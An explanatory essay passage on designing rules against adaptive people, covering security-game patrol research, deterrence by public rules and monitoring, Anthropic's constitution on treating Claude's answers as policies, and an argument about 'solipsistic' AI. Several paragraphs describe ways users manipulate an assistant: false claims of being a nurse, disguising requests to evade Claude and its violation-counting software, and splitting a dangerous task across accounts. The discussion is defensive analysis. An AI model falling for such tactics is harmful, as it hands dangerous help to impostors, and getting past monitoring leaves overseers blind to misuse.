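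Covering A on a random 75% of nights loses 0.25 a night more than always covering A if attackers choose at random. If a share *s* of attackers have learned that the guard always covers A and the rest still choose at random, always covering A loses 0.5 + 0.5*s* a night, so it remains the better policy until half of them have learned it. The nights must be random because an attacker who worked out a fixed rota of three nights at A and one at B would take 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5.

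### When the two sides want different things

The guarantee holds because the attacker gains exactly what the guard loses. The attacker's best attack is therefore the guard's worst case, so a policy that is safe against a perfect attacker is also safe against one who makes mistakes. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game of this kind with finitely many choices has such a policy, and that no other policy gives a lower worst-case loss.

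Now suppose that A is a museum's archive and B is its jewellery. Losing the archive costs the museum 3, but a thief can sell it for only 1. Losing the jewellery costs the museum 1, and the thief can sell it for 3. If the guard covers the archive on a share *p* of nights and the jewellery on the rest, the thief expects 1 − *p* from the archive and 3*p* from the jewellery. A guard who assumes the thief is perfectly rational covers the archive on 25% of nights, so the thief expects 0.75 from either room. Under the standard assumption, he breaks the tie in the guard's favour and goes for the jewellery, and she loses an average of 0.25 a night. If he goes for the archive instead, she loses an average of 2.25.

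Covering the archive 75% of the time would still cap her loss at 0.75, but that is three times what she would lose to the perfectly rational thief assumed in the standard calculation. When interests were directly opposed, the same policy was best both for the worst case and against a perfect opponent. In the museum, these call for different policies, and the choice between them depends on how people really behave.

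### Patrol models tested on people

Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California and its collaborators built patrol-planning software on Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a random patrol and the attacker responds after observing it. Los Angeles International Airport used an early system, ARMOR. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, note that ARMOR and two other deployed systems, IRIS and GUARDS, assumed perfectly rational attackers, and that this assumption could make the systems less effective.

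One alternative is quantal response, also called Boltzmann rationality, where λ measures how reliably the attacker picks good targets. Another is MATCH, which *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes as the best algorithm up to 2013. MATCH limits the effect of the attacker's mistakes without predicting them. When the attacker deviates from his best choice, the defender's extra loss is at most β times what the attacker gives up. The table applies all these approaches to the museum, with λ and β set to 1.

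| What the guard plans for | Time covering the archive | Loss to a perfect thief | Loss to a noisy thief | Loss if he always takes the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect thief | 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Limited damage from mistakes (MATCH) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| A noisy thief | 63% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| The worst case | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best row depends on the thief, so the researchers had to test people. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) report experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. In the basic version, three guards protected eight targets, modelled on the airport's eight terminals, and players chose one target to attack. They could see the rewards and penalties at each target and the probability that a guard was there.

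An earlier comparison had gone badly for quantal response. Over more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH significantly outperformed it, even after the researchers had tuned λ on a good deal of data and left β alone. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in the assumption that people calculate expected values. They replaced the expected value with a simple weighted sum,

attractiveness = −9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

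where the penalty is a negative number. They estimated the weights from only 33 players. Ten percentage points more coverage put people off as much as a drop of 2.7 points in the reward. In a separate test on 100 sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

They then compared patrols planned with the new model and patrols planned with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts the sets in which one method did significantly better.

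| Attackers | New noisy-choice model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against them, the noisy-choice patrol also beat a patrol planned for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 sets, and did so significantly in 19. The experts were still far from perfectly rational. Under the fitted quantal response model, when two targets differ by one point in expected value, experts choose the better one 71% of the time and online workers 68%.

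The advantage over MATCH is less secure. It shrank whenever the attackers or the game differed from those used to fit the weights, and recovered when Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights. When they gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned its β, the score among online workers fell to 5 against 3. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing what people pay attention to, which a cautious method could also use. The researchers also picked sets of payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different patrols, so the choice of method probably matters less often than the scores suggest.

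These experiments measured how well people respond to a patrol they can see, not how many steps ahead they reason. A real attacker has to work out the patrol from a few observations. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes an experiment by Pita and co-authors in which participants had a similarly limited view. The best patrol was designed to account for anchoring, a bias in how people estimate the probabilities of the defender's actions.

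In wildlife protection, the data are also a problem because rangers find snares mostly where they patrol. Their records miss attacks in the places they avoid, and a model fitted to those records may keep sending them back to the same areas. Nguyen and colleagues thought that forest protection could supply plenty of data for tuning. But *Beware the Soothsayer*, by Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, which studies smuggling of goods such as drugs and ivory, argues that earlier behaviour models need unrealistically large training sets. Counting the snares found would not show which patrol is better either, since the count rises both when rangers search well and when poachers set more snares. To find out, a park service would have to assign the two kinds of patrol at random to comparable areas and survey all of them afterwards.

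Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to computer security. *Beyond Best Response* simulated a defender who places decoys in a network to trap intruders. Planning for a noisy intruder beat planning for a perfectly rational one in all 144 scenarios where the defender was wrong about the intruder, with gains of 46% to 175%. The researchers expected the noisy-choice plan to win by spreading decoys more widely, but for moderately rational intruders the two plans were nearly identical. The difference came from ties like the one in the museum. The perfect-rationality calculation assumed the intruder would break every tie in the defender's favour, which overstated the defender's result by about half a point in one network and 17 points in the other. The flaw in that calculation is real, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much real defenders would gain, because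 no people took part and most of the simulated intruders were noisy by design.

Moderately confused intruders did the most damage in these simulations. A defender who plans for a brilliant intruder can therefore be wrong to assume that less capable ones will be easier to handle.

Even a model with the right depth and noise may mispredict people if it has the wrong weights for gains and losses. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate AI systems that maximise average payoff against people who follow prospect theory, in which a loss typically weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A fraud with a 60% chance of gaining $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100 earns $20 on average, but someone with that aversion to losses would value it at 60 − 90 = −30. A filter designer who assumed that people would attempt every fraud that is profitable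 on average would overestimate the threat from this person, however many steps ahead they can think.

### What each remedy requires

Designers who cannot measure people's depth precisely have several remedies, which differ in what they need to know instead.

| Remedy | What the designer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a mixture of depths | How many people reason at each depth, before and after they learn the rule | The mixture changes as people learn |
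| Use a rule that still works when public | What each outcome costs, and often what people gain by cheating | Costs more than necessary if few people cheat |
| Monitor after release and correct | What misuse looks like, and how much there was before | The harm comes first |
| Commit to a response | How people will react, and whether they see and believe the commitment | The designer has to carry it out |

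A mixture does not need precise proportions. The guard with sites A and B only has to know whether more or less than half of the attackers have learned her rule. If the true figure is 10%, a rough estimate is enough. If it is near 50%, a small error can lead her to make the worse choice, but that choice is then only slightly worse. A bigger difficulty is that her own choice changes the figure, because the longer she always covers A, the more attackers learn that she does.

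A public rule removes the need to track what people have learned. Suppose the invented pharmacy announces that it will check a random share *c* of reports of lost medicine. A false report gets a patient $20 worth of medicine, but if she is caught, she loses automatic refills worth $80 to her. A patient gains on average by lying only if 20(1 − *c*) is more than 80*c*, so if the pharmacy checks more than one report in five, she loses on average, no matter how many patients know the rule. But the pharmacy has to know how much a patient can gain by lying. Someone who could sell the medicine for $200 would be deterred only if the pharmacy checked more than 71% of reports. The check must also distinguish medicine that was lost from medicine that was sold.

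Monitoring needs a recognisable sign of misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with its Claude models from a single week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations. Chance alone could turn five into two or eight the following week, so a sample this size could miss a doubling of misuse. A larger sample would fix that, but people who disguise a request well enough to get past Claude may also get past the software that counts violations, however many conversations it checks. A low count is reassuring only if the company has a separate way to find disguised requests, such as paying testers to make them.

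Monitoring also suits harms that a designer can undo, as when a shop withdraws a discount code after a bad week. It is less suited to the release of instructions for a weapon, because a developer can't withdraw them.

Commitments are the most demanding option for the designer. The pharmacy's checks deter people only if it keeps checking after false reports have become rare, when each check seems a waste of money. Patients also have to notice the checks. According to Cooper and colleagues, drivers on the one-lane bridge did not understand the car's punishment without the horn. In security games, the defender may not even know whether the attacker has watched the patrol. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows that this uncertainty doesn't matter in many cases. If guards who can cover a group of targets could also cover any part of that group, every optimal commitment is also part of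 a Nash equilibrium, so the defender can use the same patrol whether or not the attacker has seen it. The museum meets this condition, but the theorem assumes an attacker who best-responds, and the 25% patrol it supports there did worst against a noisy thief.

### Everyone who might send the same message

An assistant that talks to millions of people cannot work out each person's intentions separately, and it usually can't check what they say about themselves. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, therefore treats Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Claude should imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and ask which response would be best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a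 thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to harm others.

If 1,000 people send the same message, and an answer is worth one unit to each of the 999 honest ones, Claude should answer unless the remaining person would do more than 999 units of harm with it. Claude should therefore sometimes refuse a request even when 99.9% of the people who send it are honest. The constitution applies this reasoning to requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, which Claude should refuse even when the sender is probably doing vaccine research.

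However, Claude's answer to a message affects who sends it. Suppose Claude gives a sensitive answer to anyone who claims to be a nurse, and 999 nurses and one impostor make the claim. Another 49 impostors then learn that the claim works and make it too. If each nurse gains one unit of benefit, the answer was worth giving as long as the single impostor would do less than 999 units of harm. With 50 impostors, it is worth giving only if each would do less than about 20. A model that considers only the people who would have sent the message before the rule existed makes the same mistake as the pharmacy's designers. The instruction to imagine everyone "plausibly" sending a message can include people who would send it only after learning the rule, but it doesn't specify how many of them Claude should imagine.

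For the most dangerous requests this number doesn't matter, because Claude refuses whatever the mixture of people asking. Like the guard's 75% policy, refusing works at any depth of reasoning but has a drawback, since Claude also turns away honest researchers. For ordinary medical or legal questions, Claude has to judge the mixture under the constitution, which warns against erring in either direction. The failures it lists include refusing reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms and assuming bad intent unnecessarily.

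Evidence that users can't easily fake helps with that judgment. If a business that builds a product on Claude tells it that the business works with medical teams in intensive care, Claude should be more willing to answer questions about medication. If the business tells Claude to treat all users as anonymous members of the public, whatever they claim, Claude should be more cautious. The business's statement is better evidence than a user's claim to be a nurse, because anyone can type that claim, while a business that lies could lose its account and contract.

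Someone can also divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. Claude can consider who would plausibly ask the whole series if the questions come in one conversation, but not if they come from ten accounts. According to the constitution, Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that aren't visible in a single conversation, and it may send Claude more specific guidance, for instance about known ways of tricking it. So Anthropic holds most of the evidence on how people respond to the policy Claude is reasoning about.

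The constitution describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave. Anthropic uses it in training, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. To test the policy-level guidance, researchers could let people return for several sessions after learning which claims get an answer, then measure how much dangerous help they obtained and how many honest users Claude refused.

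### Modelling people or taking part with them

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that better models of how people adapt will never be enough. They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as though the world were a fixed source of feedback. In their opening story, rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its job, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Such situations usually have several possible stable arrangements, some much better than others. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society picks one of these arrangements and keeps revising it, and they want AI systems to take part in that process instead of predicting it from outside.

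Their formal claim is that optimising against past behaviour can be self-undermining, meaning that a change that improves results on the old data makes results after deployment worse. In the example of the guard with sites A and B, her loss against the random attackers in her records is 1.5 − *p*, so more time at A always looks better. Against attackers who respond, more time at A lowers her loss only up to 75%, and beyond that raises it. Moving from 75% to 100% cuts her loss on the old records from 0.75 to 0.5 but raises her real loss from 0.75 to 1.

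Trivedi and colleagues prove the effect under narrower conditions than their title suggests. Other people's adaptation has to harm the system's owner, and the harm has to outweigh the direct benefit of the change. Adaptation can also help, as it did when the teachers in Ho and colleagues' study adapted to a learner. A safety measure that people exploit only slightly may still be worth having.

They then consider the objection that a capable enough system could also predict the adaptation. They reject it on two grounds, either of which they think may be sufficient.

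Some responses cannot be predicted. Nobody has data on how people respond to a system that has never existed, and people may react to the prediction itself. A system that models people who are modelling the system also faces a regress. It has to stop somewhere, and there it treats someone's behaviour as fixed again. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts.

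These difficulties are real, but none of them rules out useful prediction. Björkegren and colleagues had no records of Kenyans gaming their app, but the rule they built from paid trials still held up better than the ordinary one once people could see the formula. A forecast can still come true when people react to it, as the published bridge forecast did. Cutting off the regress does little harm when people cut it off early themselves, as most do in the beauty contest. The guard can choose the 75% policy without forecasting what the attackers will do. Markets are an unusually hard case because anyone who spots a predictable pattern in prices can make money by trading on it, which removes the pattern, whereas few patients have that kind of incentive to study a pharmacy.

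The only part of this argument that still holds is its warning about scale. An experiment with 1,557 people over a few weeks is weak evidence about a system that a billion people use for years, especially if the system changes what they learn to do for themselves. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of junior radiologists who train with an AI system's annotations and may never develop the skill to catch its mistakes.

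The second ground is legitimacy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a perfect forecaster would not be entitled to decide for everyone. People affected by a decision should be able to contest it and contribute what only they know. People also disagree about values, and any single objective favours some people's values over others'. Trivedi and colleagues treat these points as limits on what a system may do, not as considerations to weigh against efficiency.

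Part of this is itself a prediction. They write that people who see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it or get round it until it stops working. A good enough model would include that reaction, so this part of the second ground depends on the first. The moral part is independent, because a patient whom the pharmacy wrongly refuses deserves a hearing even if the refusal rate is exactly what the designers forecast. But some people have a weaker claim to be heard than others. Nobody thinks the guard should consult burglars about her patrol, and a spam filter doesn't become illegitimate because spammers had no say in it.

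The best reply to Trivedi and colleagues is that participation also requires a model of how people will act. If the pharmacy invites patients to help write its refill rule, those who want extra medicine can argue for fewer checks. They may also misreport what they want, which few voting rules can prevent, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows. Trivedi and colleagues recommend mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules by predicting how people will act under each one. They also want developers to test systems against opponents who adapt, and concede that any workable test must cut off the regress of strategic reasoning at some depth. Their remedy therefore also requires deciding how much strategic reasoning to assume.

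This reply does not answer one of their points. When several scholarship thresholds produce the same number of mistakes, even an accurate forecast cannot settle whether it is worse to accept unqualified applicants who game the criteria or to refuse honest ones. Someone has to make that judgment, and the applicants' own views should carry more weight in it than a model of their behavior.

Developers have tried small versions of this. Anthropic (2023) reports a public consultation on the principles for a language model, in which about 1,100 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes showed broad agreement but also two distinct groups of opinion. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. Participants therefore had some say in the rules, though the company still decided how to translate their votes into principles. Because the consultation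 took place before training, it also could not reflect how people adapt to the finished model. Trivedi and colleagues want a process that continues as people adapt.
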